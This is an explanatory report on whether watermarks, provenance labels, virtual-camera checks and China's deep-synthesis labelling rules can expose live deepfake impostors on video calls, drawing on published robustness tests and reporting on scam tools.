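Even if a voice enters the calling app with a good watermark, the app will probably suppress background noise first, and a watermark is technically faint noise. In *The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks under Speech Enhancement*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six watermarks on 200 recordings, with thresholds that allowed 1% false alarms. Detectors still found 98.0% of the marks after one ordinary noise suppressor and 99.7% after another. But two newer enhancers, which use a language model to regenerate the speech instead of filtering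 it, erased nearly every mark. If calling apps adopt such enhancers for better sound, they will unintentionally remove watermarks.

Echo cancellation, in which the app estimates how much of the other person's voice has leaked from loudspeaker to microphone and subtracts it, is harder to assess because researchers have tended to test adding an echo to marked speech instead. In Hao and colleagues' test, adding an echo lowered detection from 93% to 80%. A canceller should do little to a voice that arrives through a virtual microphone, since no loudspeaker sound leaks into it. Poor cancellation at the employee's end, however, could send the impostor's marked voice back into the meeting as part of the employee's own stream.

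The codec comes next. *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) tested five watermarks by embedding them in 200 five-second clips and processing the clips in many ways. The table gives the share of marked clips detected at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Processing | Timbre | WavMark | AudioSeal | MaskMark | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus codec, 24 kbit/s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
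| Frequencies above 4 kHz removed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Speech stretched or shortened by up to 5% | 100% | 44% | 35% | 100% | 74% |
| Neural codec, 24 kbit/s | 68% | 0% | 100% | 15% | 26% |
| Neural speech codec, 4.8 kbit/s | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 44% |

Opus is the usual speech codec in WebRTC, so the first row is encouraging for watermarking, but the result does not hold for every design. Hao and colleagues' detector found 97% of marks after Opus at 96 kbit/s but only 8% at 48 kbit/s, where it also wrongly accepted half of the speech it should have rejected. Even without a codec, its false-alarm rate was 19%. Each watermark therefore has to be tested separately for robustness to Opus.

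Neural codecs are a more general threat because they discard fine detail and generate a plausible replacement. In *CochlearMark*, detection after one such codec fell from 87% at 24 kbit/s to 20% at 6 kbit/s. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) reports that the best system tested detected only 51% of marks after two randomly chosen neural codecs in a row, and 24% after three. Most calls still use conventional codecs, but the low bitrates of neural codecs are useful on poor connections.

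Packet loss does much less harm to watermarks than to signatures. If 1% of packets are lost and the app fills the gaps with plausible sound, about 1% of the speech lacks the mark and the detector's average barely changes. Timing is a bigger concern, because when packets arrive unevenly, many apps play speech slightly faster or slower to keep their buffer at the right level. The third row of the table shows that this can hide some marks, although apps do it only briefly.

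A detector may also have to start in the middle of a conversation, and tests disagree about which watermarks it could still detect. *CRAW* (2026) compared six watermarks after cutting off the start of each clip. On F1, which combines missed marks and false alarms into a score from 0 to 1 (best), Timbre scored 0.99, AudioSeal 0.10 and WavMark 0.01. *SoK* (Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, 2025), a systematic study of nine watermarks, also found that cuts impaired most of them, but WavMark was among the few exceptions. *SoK* measured recovered bits instead of F1, which may explain part of the difference. Timbre did well in both studies.

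If the employee dials in by phone, the gateway removes frequencies above roughly 3.4 kHz. Four of O'Reilly and colleagues' five watermarks survived a similar filter, and five of the six in *CRAW* scored at least 0.99 after resampling to the telephone rate of 8 kHz. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking* (2026) explains why others fail. Its normal mark occupies frequencies from 2,153 to 7,321 Hz, a range that holds only 4.5% of the energy in a set of telephone recordings. When the signer moved the mark down to 345–3,618 Hz, all 72 recordings passed under every kind of processing tested. The signer picks the lower range after detecting that the recording is narrowband, but a voice service that feeds a video meeting cannot detect that one participant has dialled in. It would have to use the lower range for everyone and accept slightly worse sound.

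Most of these figures come from tests that applied one kind of processing at a time, but a real call applies several. O'Reilly and colleagues also set a separate threshold for each kind, which an app could not do without knowing how the sound had been processed. *SSTMark* (2026) comes closer to real conditions by fixing its thresholds beforehand on clean, unmarked speech. The most realistic trial is Hao and colleagues' eight-day study, in which five people spoke over a live internet call and the detector found the mark in every session. The trial was small and used the researchers' own app at both ends.

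### Marked video after scaling and re-encoding

Scaling is a modest problem for Video Seal because its extractor shrinks every frame to 256 by 256 pixels anyway. If a media server sends the employee a version of the picture only 180 pixels high, the pattern loses some of its finest detail but keeps the coarser part.

Compression does more damage because a video codec saves space by storing each frame mostly as changes from its neighbours and dropping faint differences, such as the watermark. Fernandez and colleagues included simulated H.264 compression in training so that the embedder would learn patterns that survive it. They report better results than earlier methods when compression is combined with cropping or rotation. A media server that re-encodes the stream compresses it a second time, and the app lowers the bitrate further when the connection is poor.

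Averaging over frames recovers some of the loss. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent readings, so averaging 60 frames, or two seconds of video, would reduce it by a factor of almost eight if every frame were independent. They are not, because groups of four frames share one pattern and the codec builds frames from one another. If two seconds supply about 15 independent readings, the error falls by a factor of just under four. A file can supply minutes of frames, but on a call the employee needs an answer within seconds. If the app also replaces the background, it removes the part of the mark that was there.

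### False alarms over half an hour

Short windows of audio contain little evidence of a watermark. *Efficient Speech Watermarking for Speech Synthesis via Progressive Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tests clips of one to two seconds and flags a clip as watermarked if at least seven of eight expected bits match. If unmarked speech produces random bits, nine of the 256 possible patterns, or 3.5%, would pass this test. A half-hour call has 1,800 one-second windows, so a call with only unmarked speech would trigger about 63 false alarms.

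A much stricter detector, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per window, still has trouble. If the windows are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the call is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1800 ≈ 0.83

A company with 10,000 such calls a day would see warnings on about 8,300 of them, even if nobody was using AI.

The usual remedy is to pool windows. Suppose the app divides the call into 180 blocks of ten seconds and warns only if at least three windows in a block are positive. There are 120 ways to choose three windows from ten, so the chance of a false alarm in one block is about 120 × 0.001³, or roughly one in eight million. The table compares this rule with looser ones. The last column assumes that the detector catches the mark in half of all windows of marked speech.

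| Positive windows required in ten | Honest calls with a false alarm | Average wait for a correct warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 2 seconds |
| 2 | 0.8% | about 4 seconds |
| 3 | 0.002% | about 6 seconds |

With the strictest rule, the company would get one false warning about every five days. But this rule also delays real warnings, especially on a bad line. If the detector finds the mark in only one window in ten, the rule takes more than two minutes on average to trigger. Pauses also cause delays, especially for designs such as the one in *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* (2026), which concentrates the mark in voiced parts of speech.

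It is also generous to assume that windows are independent, because windows from one call share a speaker, a microphone and a line. In the extreme case, one honest voice in 1,000 might trigger the detector in every window, and no other voice ever would. Only 0.1% of calls would then have false alarms, but pooling would remove none of them, and the same people would set off warnings on every call they made. Hao and colleagues smooth their detector's output by dropping the highest and lowest recent scores and averaging the rest. This helps with brief disturbances but not with a voice that is consistently misread.

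### Who would run the detector

The provider's server can decode each participant's stream and check it for a watermark on everyone's behalf, unless the meeting is end-to-end encrypted, in which case the check has to run on a participant's device. The calling app on the employee's computer is the natural place for it, since the app decodes each caller's sound before mixing it with the others.

The sender's app would receive the watermark at its clearest, before the codec and the network degrade it. But the impostor controls that computer and could modify the app to report that it found nothing.

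A separate phone next to the employee's loudspeaker could check the sound for a watermark without cooperation from the calling app. Wen and colleagues replayed and re-recorded watermarked audio, using five samples per watermark. At half a metre, recovery fell to about chance for every watermark except WavMark and Timbre, and recovery was worse at greater distances.

Telephone carriers can process the speech in ordinary phone calls, so they could protect customers who install nothing. But they would have to analyse everybody's conversations, and would have only narrowband sound to work with. In calls made through encrypted apps, a carrier has no more access to the speech than the media server does.

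A detector will usually recognise only the watermark it was trained with, wherever it runs. AudioSeal's detector cannot read SynthID, Google's watermark, so an app would need a detector for each vendor. Ten detectors that each raise a false alarm on 0.1% of windows would together raise one on nearly 1%. *VoxWatermark* (2026) offers a possible solution, with a large public dataset of several kinds of watermark and a baseline detector for them.

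If a vendor shares its watermark detector, anyone who has it can check whether an attempt to remove the mark has worked. The vendor could keep the detector private and check audio on its own servers, but then the employee's app would have to send it the conversation, which defeats the purpose of end-to-end encryption.

### What a cooperating service can do

Watermarking works best when a company runs the generator on its own servers. The company can mark speech during generation and link the mark to an account, and the customer never handles the unmarked output. Zhong and colleagues note that Chatterbox, a text-to-speech system from Resemble AI, already applies a watermark called Perth by default. Watermarking is also promising for live avatars, because most impostors would have to rent them.

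*VocBulwark* (2026) builds the watermark into the speech generator and carries 500 bits a second. After Opus compression at 16 to 64 kbit/s, between 95.6% and 99.99% of the bits were correct, depending on the generator and the bitrate. A 32-bit account number, enough for four billion customers, would fit about 15 times into each second. At the lowest accuracy, a single copy would arrive intact only 24% of the time, but a majority vote over 15 copies would almost always give the right number if the errors were independent. Errors probably cluster, as they did for Rabhi and colleagues, so in practice a detector might need several seconds of audio. Police could also use the number to identify an account to investigate after the call.

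A determined customer can still process the sound on his own computer before it reaches the calling app. Wen and colleagues tested nine watermarks against 22 kinds of distortion in 109 settings, and none of the watermarks withstood them all. O'Reilly and colleagues got similarly discouraging results, but accept that an imperfect mark can still deter misuse. Many fraudsters will use the easiest tool and leave its output unaltered. A more serious limit is that marking at the source requires every maker of generators to take part, which Wen and colleagues doubt is practical on a large scale.

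### No mark on the fake officer

If the impostor in the example generated his voice through a service that watermarks its output, the employee's app could warn her after about six seconds of speech, well before she had set up a transfer. But he runs the software himself and has no reason to add a watermark.

The app would therefore find no watermark in his voice or face, just as it would find none on a call from the real officer. Suppose one impostor in ten used a cooperating service, the detector caught all of those, and honest callers' audio and video almost never carried a mark. An unmarked call would then be only a tenth less likely to be fraudulent than an unchecked call. An app that displayed "no AI detected" on that evidence would give the employee a reason to trust the impostor.

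## Tools that users run themselves, without marks

Labels and AI declarations in signed metadata fail in the example call for the same reason as watermarks: the impostor runs his own software. The argument against relying on any of these marks is short:

1. A mark can reveal AI-generated media only if the generator adds it.
2. Whoever controls the generator decides whether it does.
3. Impostors have a reason to choose generators that add no mark.
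4. The absence of a mark is therefore no evidence that a caller is real.

How much unmarked tools weaken a provenance scheme depends on what software an impostor can get, whether developers can build a mark he can't switch off, and whether he would bother to avoid one.

### Free tools for a live face and voice

Firc and colleagues ran the live face swaps described earlier with DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion, two open-source programs that anyone can download, run and modify. DeepFaceLive needs a model trained on the target's face, while FaceFusion needs only a few photographs. The test computer had an Nvidia RTX 5080, a high-end gaming graphics card. The median time to complete a requested gesture was 3.6 seconds with FaceFusion, 4.0 with DeepFaceLive and 3.1 without a swap.

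Such swaps can flicker, show errors at the edge of the replaced area, or stop resembling the target when the head turns far to one side. The researchers matched performers and targets by gender and ethnic group, because a mismatch in either most reliably spoils a swap. An impostor therefore needs to look somewhat like the chief financial officer, or to have an accomplice who does. Firc and colleagues do not describe a watermark in either program's output.

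The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) examines 17 face-swapping tools that its researchers found on darknet forums, Telegram and other social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Only five could swap faces in real time, and only three of those could feed a virtual camera or something equivalent. Nine of the 17 ran on the user's own device and eight on a company's servers. These counts reflect what developers advertise, because the researchers relied on the tools' documentation and websites and did not run the tools. They compared the tools on 16 criteria, from lighting to price, but did not include marking.

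None of the 17 programs could clone a voice, so an impostor needs another program for that. Voice conversion requires less hardware than a face swap, and some of the converters described earlier run on an ordinary processor. The converters' developers measured the delays themselves, and the delays may be longer for an impostor who runs a face swap on the same computer.

### Software sold to fraud groups

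Closed software can also produce output without marks. 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* describes a Microsoft Teams call between a reporter and a live copy of himself. The man on the other end used a gaming laptop and Haotian AI, a program marketed to scammers. He pinched his cheek, covered his nose and stroked his chin without breaking the illusion.

Huxiu's *“崩老头”屹立在AI 风口之上* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that the business charges $1,998 for a year's access and another $498 for a custom face. The buyer needs at least an RTX 4080 graphics card. The sellers set up the software remotely, update it as AI models improve, and make house calls in parts of Cambodia. The face can still distort when the user spreads his fingers in front of it. In April 2026, the company added a service for getting past banks' face checks.

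Haotian AI's cryptocurrency wallet has received more than $4 million since October 2023. Huxiu divides this total by the annual fee to estimate nearly 2,000 buyers. The true number would be smaller if some payments were for renewals or custom faces.

The program is a paid product probably built on free software. beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*, which excerpts the 404 Media investigation, describes it as likely based on open-source face-swap tools, with technical support as its real value. Huxiu likewise reports that security researchers found many open-source components in it.

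Stricter rules for open-weight releases would therefore not be enough. The seller of a closed program controls the code and could add a watermark, but a seller whose customers are scammers would lose business by doing so. If buyers can choose a supplier that never adds a mark, they don't need to know how to remove one. According to Huxiu, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime counts more than ten suppliers of deepfake software to fraud groups on South-East Asia's Telegram markets.

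### Marks outside the model and marks in its weights

The second premise is easiest to defend when one program generates the voice or picture and another adds the watermark. A user with the source code can then skip the watermarking step. Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* that users can do this by "removing a single line of code".

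*VocBulwark*, the speech watermark that can carry an account number many times a second, adds a small trained module to the generator. It leaves the original weights, the numbers that determine what the model produces, unchanged. It assumes that the adversary has no access to the model and can only manipulate finished speech. This is reasonable for a hosted service but not for a program on the impostor's own computer.

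The alternative is to put the mark in the weights themselves, so that ordinary generation produces marked output and there is no separate step to skip. Ren, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *P2Mark*, do this for the decoder, the last stage of a speech generator, which turns an intermediate representation into sound. If W₀ is a table of weights in the original decoder, the released version contains

W = W₀ + BSA

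B and A are small matrices learned during training, and S is a diagonal matrix that encodes the message. The developer publishes only the sum W. Before release, the developer can change the message by recalculating S, without retraining the model.

In tests on 1,000 speech samples, the detector read 16-bit messages with an accuracy of 1.00. A standard measure of speech quality fell only from 3.25 to 3.21 for one of the two decoders. With 32-bit messages, the quality score fell to 3.04.

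Ren and colleagues conclude that attackers cannot remove the mark even when the code and weights are public. This is convincing if the attacker can only edit code, but it doesn't account for an attacker who uses the original, unmarked decoder instead. The researchers built one version on HiFi-GAN, a widely used public decoder, and anyone who can get the original weights doesn't need to remove the mark from the new ones. A developer could avoid this by releasing only marked weights from the start, but that wouldn't help with models that are already public.

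Rebuffi and colleagues tried putting a 64-bit watermark in two parts of image generators, the main model and the decoder. When they trained it into the main model of a diffusion model, a common type of image generator, the detector still read 94.8% of bits correctly on average after various distortions, almost as many as when separate code added the mark. This method adds no delay, which would suit a live call. However, the mark can be lost when someone trains the model further with LoRA, a method that needs little compute. A mark in the decoder is unaffected by changes to the main model, but a user can replace the decoder.

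### How further training weakens a mark

The clearest measurements of this forgetting come from text generators. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), researchers put marks in the weights of two language models and then trained the models further on ordinary text. *OpenMarkX* (2025) describes a similar test of another method. The table gives the share of marked texts that the detectors still found.

| Method | Further training | False-alarm rate | Marked texts detected |
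|---|---|---|---|
| *WoE Wrote It?* | 1,000 steps | 1% | 60–66% |
| Two earlier methods in the same test | 1,000 steps | 1% | 17–39% |
| *OpenMarkX* | 300 steps | 5% | 70% |
| *OpenMarkX* | 1,500 steps | 5% | 37% |

These percentages are for single texts, and a call offers many chances to detect a mark. Suppose a voice watermark weakened as much as the marks in *WoE Wrote It?*, and an app warned whenever at least three of ten stretches of speech tested positive. If the stretches were independent, a detector that found 60% of marks would warn in 99% of cases, while one that found 17% would warn in 23%. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per stretch, real speech would trigger a warning about once in 9,000 groups of ten. The better marks might therefore remain useful on a call after moderate retraining.

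Speech and video may behave differently from text, though, and an impostor can train a model for longer. He may also weaken a mark unintentionally, because preparing a model for DeepFaceLive normally involves training it on the target's face. A mark in the weights makes the second premise less absolute, since the user needs more effort or another model to avoid the mark. The premise still holds in practice as long as unmarked models are free to download.

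### A mark in the officer's own recordings

The first premise has an exception. *VoiceMark* (2025) describes a watermark for recordings of a real person. If somebody clones the voice from a marked recording, the clone carries the mark too, even though the cloning software wasn't designed to add it. The embedder hides the mark in features that describe the speaker, which the cloning software has to copy to reproduce the voice. *VoiceMark* reports more than 95% accuracy in detecting the mark after cloning, compared with around 50% for earlier methods.

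A company could mark its chief financial officer's speeches and interviews before publishing them. A mark on a later call would then suggest that the caller had cloned the voice from one of those recordings, because the officer's live voice would have no mark. But an impostor needs only one unmarked sample, perhaps from an old interview, a bystander's video or a short phone call to the officer. The result also concerns voice cloning from a short sample and may not apply to live conversion.

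### The case for default marks

Supporters of marking can still argue for marks by default, because many fraudsters wouldn't turn them off. Haotian AI's sales support this argument. Its customers pay about $2,000 a year for software that is probably mostly free, presumably because they can't or don't want to set it up themselves. If free tools marked their output and removing the mark took skill, some of these people would be caught.

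A seller needs to remove the mark only once and can then distribute the unmarked tool to every customer, so the extra cost per user is small. And $2,000 is a small expense for a gang that hopes for a single large transfer.

Fraudsters also use mainstream hosted services, even though the provider may notice. Huxiu reports that OpenAI detected a fraud network in the Cambodian border town of Poipet that used ChatGPT to create fake passports, legal notices and trading screens. KT, another program for scammers, builds models such as GPT and Gemini into its chat tools.

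Scammers also have reason to use hosted voices. According to SmarterArticles, Heiding and colleagues' study of AI-voiced scam calls estimates that an operation using a human caller on average American wages would lose about $27 an hour, while one using some AI voices, including those from Gemini and ElevenLabs, would make a profit. The estimates use a payment rate borrowed from legitimate industries, so the exact profits mean little. But if hosted voices are cheaper than people, marking them would cover a kind of fraud that is likely to grow.

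Marks can also help investigators after the call. *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech service that gives each registered user a separate message and embeds it in everything that user generates. After other AI models had re-synthesised the speech, the detector recovered the message with an average accuracy of 87.6%. The system could identify the source among up to 10,000 users. Police would need a recording of the call and an account that leads to a real person. A fraudster who registers with a stolen identity might still leave payment or network records.

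The effect of default marks would depend on how many impostors use hosted tools rather than local ones, and nobody appears to have published a count of incidents that distinguishes the two. Eight of the 17 tools in the World Economic Forum's report are hosted, but that does not show how many impostors use them, since thousands of criminals may use one program and none another. According to the report, some hosted face-swapping services offer a real-time preview but need further processing in the cloud, which limits their use in a live call. Impostors therefore probably use local tools more often for live fake faces than for fake voices.

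The missing number determines how much the absence of a mark can reassure anyone. In the earlier example, where one impostor in ten used a marking service, it offered hardly any reassurance. If half of impostors used marking tools and a detector found 90% of the marks, the absence of a mark would multiply the odds of fraud by 0.55. To cut the odds to a tenth, nearly all impostors would have to use marking tools and the detector would have to find nearly all the marks. The fourth premise is slightly too strong, because the absence of a mark is some evidence that a call is genuine, but usually not much. The share of impostors using marking tools is also likely to fall once calling apps start to display warnings, since impostors who notice that marked calls fail will change tools.

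Even if all AI-generated video were marked, the marks would miss fraud committed without a generator. *Don't Trust a Familiar Face in a Video Call Scam* (David, 2026) summarises an FBI alert from November about a North Korean scheme called FaceStealer. The attackers take over the messaging account of someone the victim knows, invite the victim to a video meeting, and play webcam footage they secretly recorded of earlier victims. They blame the lack of conversation on an audio fault and offer a "fix" that installs malware. The FBI puts the thefts at more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months. The faces in these meetings are real, so the video would correctly carry no AI mark, and checking for one would not help the victim.

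### Where distributors can still be pressed

Model-hosting sites can remove models of a particular person's face. This would hamper impostors who rely on ready-made DeepFaceLive models but would do little about FaceFusion, which uses a general face-swapping model. Removing that model would also affect its lawful users, and people who already had copies would keep them.

Code repositories could require live-synthesis projects to turn marking on by default. Careless users would then produce marked output, and removing the marks would take a deliberate act. Banning the projects would do more harm, because about 11 of the 17 tools that the World Economic Forum examined were for entertainment, social media and other creative uses. Sellers could also keep distributing modified copies elsewhere.

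App stores have more control because they review software before people install it and can remove it later. This control could matter for romance fraud. 9to5Mac describes scammers known as Yahoo Boys who held live video calls using two phones and a face-swapping app. If stores required such apps to mark their output, some of these calls would carry a mark. The requirement would not cover desktop programs downloaded from websites.

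Sellers of packaged tools are vulnerable to disruption in a way that free projects are not, because their customers rely on continuing support. If Haotian AI's Telegram groups closed, existing users might lose help and updates, and new ones would have to find another supplier. Some sellers are more exposed than others because they are easier to trace. In *Deceptive by Design*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Di Girolamo (2026) concludes that a Singapore company, HiSeven Pte., Ltd., likely operated 007TG, a suite of tools used by scam groups. But he could not match KT to any registered company where it claimed to be incorporated.

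Payment services have less influence over these sellers than over an ordinary software business. Haotian AI accepts only cryptocurrency on the Tron network, and Di Girolamo reports that the sellers he studied also take payments through platforms such as Tron, which organised crime favours. Card companies don't handle these payments, so they can't refuse them. Cryptocurrency exchanges could still freeze the money when sellers try to convert it, if investigators have identified the wallets.

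**Calling apps** can look for virtual cameras, and this is the only measure here that works during the call. The World Economic Forum recommends checking for newly installed camera drivers, duplicate devices and a change of camera during a session. Three of the eight tools it examined for replacing a camera feed installed a driver in the operating system, as the impostor's virtual camera does, and the Forum considers this type hard to detect.

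A recent police case suggests that some apps fail to detect virtual cameras. *Chinese Netizens Face Escalating Cyber Threats as Fraudsters Deploy AI Face-Swapping* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that police in Jiaozhou, Shandong province, broke up a group that turned stolen photographs into videos of people blinking and moving their heads. The group then used virtual-camera software to feed the videos into identity checks that were supposed to require a live camera. It allegedly registered and sold more than 80,000 accounts.

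Honest callers also use virtual cameras, to add slides, effects or a different background. If 2% of honest calls and 90% of live fakes came through a virtual camera that the app could recognise, detecting one would multiply the odds that a call was fraudulent by 45. If one call in 100,000 was fraudulent, the flagged calls would still include roughly 2,200 honest ones for every fraudulent one. A company could sensibly require another check when a flagged caller asks for money, but it could not block everyone who uses a virtual camera.

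The impostor could also tamper with this check, as he could with a watermark detector in his own app. He could avoid virtual cameras by pointing a webcam at a good screen, though the picture would be somewhat worse. If he sends a link to an imitation of the meeting service, none of the real app's checks will run. This is one reason David advises joining meetings through the official app with an invite code.

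### The officer's face from a free program

The impostor in the example can run a free face-swap tool and a voice converter together on his own computer. He needs no account with an AI company, so the police have no user number to recover. Default marks do not stop him, though they might have stopped a less careful fraudster.

If the app detects the caller's virtual camera, it can notify her that software is supplying the picture, which is a reason to call the officer back on a number she already has. But if the real officer regularly uses a virtual camera to replace his background, she will have seen the same notice on his calls many times.

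## China's deep synthesis and labelling rules applied to calls

China has required services that swap faces or imitate voices to label their output since 10 January 2023, and more detailed rules on the form of the labels took effect on 1 September 2025. The rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public and to platforms where users publish content. They cover some live calls but are poorly suited to others.

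### The 2022 provisions

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the first set of rules jointly with the ministries for industry and public security. These are the *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022), usually called the Deep Synthesis Provisions in English. Article 23 defines "deep synthesis" as using generative algorithms to create or edit text, sound, pictures, video or virtual scenes. The definition includes voice conversion and face replacement, and nothing in it excludes live output.

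The provisions apply to anyone who uses this technology to provide an internet information service within China. That territorial limit appears in the official Chinese text, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022). It is missing from the English translation in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), part of an online archive of AI laws. The provider of the service, which may be an organisation or an individual, has most of the duties. Four articles matter most for a live face or voice:

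- Article 9 requires the provider to verify each user's real identity, for example through a mobile number, an identity card number or the state's online identity service.
- Article 14 covers consent. A provider whose users can edit faces or voices must prompt them to notify the person concerned and get that person's separate consent. It does not require the provider to check that they did, so an impostor could click past the prompt.
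- Article 16 requires the provider to add technical marks that do not interfere with use, and to keep logs.
- Article 17 requires a conspicuous label on the output of services that might confuse or mislead the public. Its list of such services includes voice imitation and face replacement.

DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), a widely used English translation, translates an earlier draft with different article numbers. The rules on consent, marks and labels are in Articles 12, 13 and 14 of that draft.

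Article 15 of the draft would have required a provider that discovered an unlabelled face swap to stop transmitting it immediately, which could have cut off a fraudulent call halfway through. The final text omits this duty, but its Article 10 does require providers to review what users submit and what the system produces, and to act against users who break the law, for instance by suspending their service. The draft also set its own fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, while the final text refers to penalties in other laws.

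### Labels for each medium

The CAC and three other government bodies issued more detailed rules in March 2025, the *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). AGORA has a full translation under the title *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). A national standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies what the labels must look and sound like. "GB" usually indicates a mandatory standard, as Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* explains. The table summarises the requirements in the standard's Chinese text, *人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025).

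| Medium | Label | Position and size |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a small "AI" mark | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle |
| Picture | Words | Edge or corner; height at least 5% of the shortest side |
| Sound | Spoken notice, or the rhythm of "AI" in Morse code | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle |
| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening picture, for at least two seconds; height as for pictures |
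| Virtual scene | Words | Edge or corner of the opening picture; height as for pictures |
| Interactive interface | Words | Near the content, or elsewhere on the screen, continuously |

On a 720-pixel-high video call, the label's text would have to be at least 36 pixels tall, which is easy to read. But a two-second label would cover about 0.1% of a half-hour meeting, and anyone who joined late would miss it. Providers may repeat the label in the middle or at the end but do not have to.

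For voice assistants, automated customer service and navigation, the standard's audio rules define the "start" and "end" as the start and end of each round of interaction. At the standard's normal speaking speed of 120 to 160 characters a minute, a six-character notice such as 人工智能合成 ("AI-synthesised") takes 2.25 to 3 seconds. A person using voice conversion could hardly hold a natural conversation with that notice before every reply. Whether the rule applies to such a person is open to interpretation, because a machine composes the replies in all three of the standard's examples. The Measures also let a provider show a notice on screen instead.

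The continuous notice on an interactive interface suits a call best, provided that the person being deceived can see that interface.

### Hidden labels and platform checks

Providers must also put a hidden label in each file's metadata, and the Measures define metadata as descriptive information in the file's header. The standard requires a field named "AIGC" containing a code for whether the content is AI-generated, the provider's name or code, and a reference number for the item. A spare field can hold a signature or similar protection, but the standard does not require providers to include either. The Measures encourage watermarks and the standard permits them, but neither requires them.

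When a service lets users download, copy or export AI-generated content, the files must contain both the visible or audible label and the metadata label.

Article 6 of the Measures then requires platforms that carry users' content to check the metadata. If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform must add a notice that it is. If the metadata has no such label but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the platform must add a notice that it may be. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects other traces of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI-generated content. In each case, the platform also adds its own name and reference number to the metadata.

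Under Article 9 of the Measures, a provider may also supply content without a visible or audible label if the user requests it, the service agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labelling, and the provider keeps the relevant logs for at least six months. Article 9 mentions only visible and audible labels, so the hidden label presumably must stay. Nobody may maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so.

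### A face-swapping service in a video chat

Suppose a man in Shanghai joins a video chat using a face swap from a Chinese app that runs the model on its own servers. The app's operator is clearly a provider, because Article 17 of the 2022 provisions lists face replacement. If the chat service instead offers the swap as a built-in effect, the chat service is the provider. It also controls the screen at both ends, so it could show a notice beside the altered face throughout the call.

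A separate app has less control. It sends its picture to a virtual camera, so only its user sees a notice in the app's own window. A label inside the picture would reach the other person, but the user could start the swap before dialling, and the two seconds for which the label is required would end before anyone answered. The standard does not define the start of a live feed, so it is unclear whether this would comply. A careful provider would keep the label in the picture for as long as the swap runs.

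No file exists during a live call, so there is no header to hold the metadata. An optional watermark might survive the call, depending on its design. If a user records the altered video in the app and exports it, the file needs both a visible label and a metadata label, unless the user has asked for a version without the visible one.

Neither the provisions nor the Measures specify whether a private call counts as dissemination. This may not matter for the face-swapping provider, because Article 17 applies the duty to content the provider generates or edits and does not mention publication. The better reading is that the provider must label the picture even in a private chat. The provider could argue that a chat between two people can't mislead "the public", but that phrase describes the service rather than each use of it, and an annex to the standard lists face replacement as a typical case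 for labelling.

The platform duties in Article 6 of China's labelling Measures refer to file metadata and "published content", which fits posts and uploads. A private call on a chat service probably falls outside these duties, though a regulator could take a broader view.

The person on the other end would probably not notice a missing label, since ordinary calls have none. The chat service would have no metadata to check and, on an end-to-end encrypted call, could not examine the picture either. An app store is more likely to notice, because it has to check the labelling documents of any app that offers generative AI before listing it. Regulators can also try the app themselves.

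Even if no label reaches the victim, the rules can help after the call. The man had to verify his identity to use the service, and the provider has logs of what he did. A CAC press statement, reposted on zgm.cn, lists tracing sources and alerting people among the purposes of labels. If the police suspect that a particular service was used, they can ask for its records and may get a name. That risk should discourage some people from using a domestic service for fraud.

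The police still need a reason to approach that provider, such as a payment record or a seized phone, and the registered identity may be stolen. If the provider keeps the logs for an unlabelled swap for only the minimum six months, it may have deleted them by the time the victim of a long romance fraud reports it.

### Digital salespeople on live streams

Chinese law is much clearer about digital humans that sell goods on live streams. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the CAC issued separate rules for live-stream shopping, *直播电商监督管理办法* (2025), which took effect on 1 February 2026. Under Article 37, anyone who runs a sales stream with an AI-generated figure must continuously remind viewers that the figure is AI-generated, not just for the two-second minimum that applies to ordinary video.

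The person or company running the stream is responsible for the figure. If they fail to label it, the regulator can order a correction, and can fine them 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if they refuse or the case is serious.

A sales stream is public, so it clearly counts as dissemination. The standard has no method for putting a metadata label in a stream that is still running, but the platform must keep the replay for at least three years after a sale, so a file exists afterward. Many people, including viewers and rival sellers, could notice a missing label. The platform must also monitor streams live and watch sellers with large audiences more closely.

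These rules could also cover a human seller who uses a face swap. Article 37 refers to images and video of people generated with "AI and other technologies", and does not depend on whether a person or a program controls the figure. However, applying it to a face swap, which only partly alters the picture of a real person, is an interpretation.

A CAC draft on "digital virtual humans" deals more directly with figures controlled by people. The consultation ran from 3 April to 6 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures*. The draft's definition covers figures that simulate human appearance through "real-human or algorithm driving modes" (Tang, 2026, *Digital Human Information Services Regulated*). The lawyer Huang explains in *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议* that human driving usually means controlling a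 figure in real time with motion capture and voice mapping. He considers lifelike, interactive figures of this kind the riskiest.

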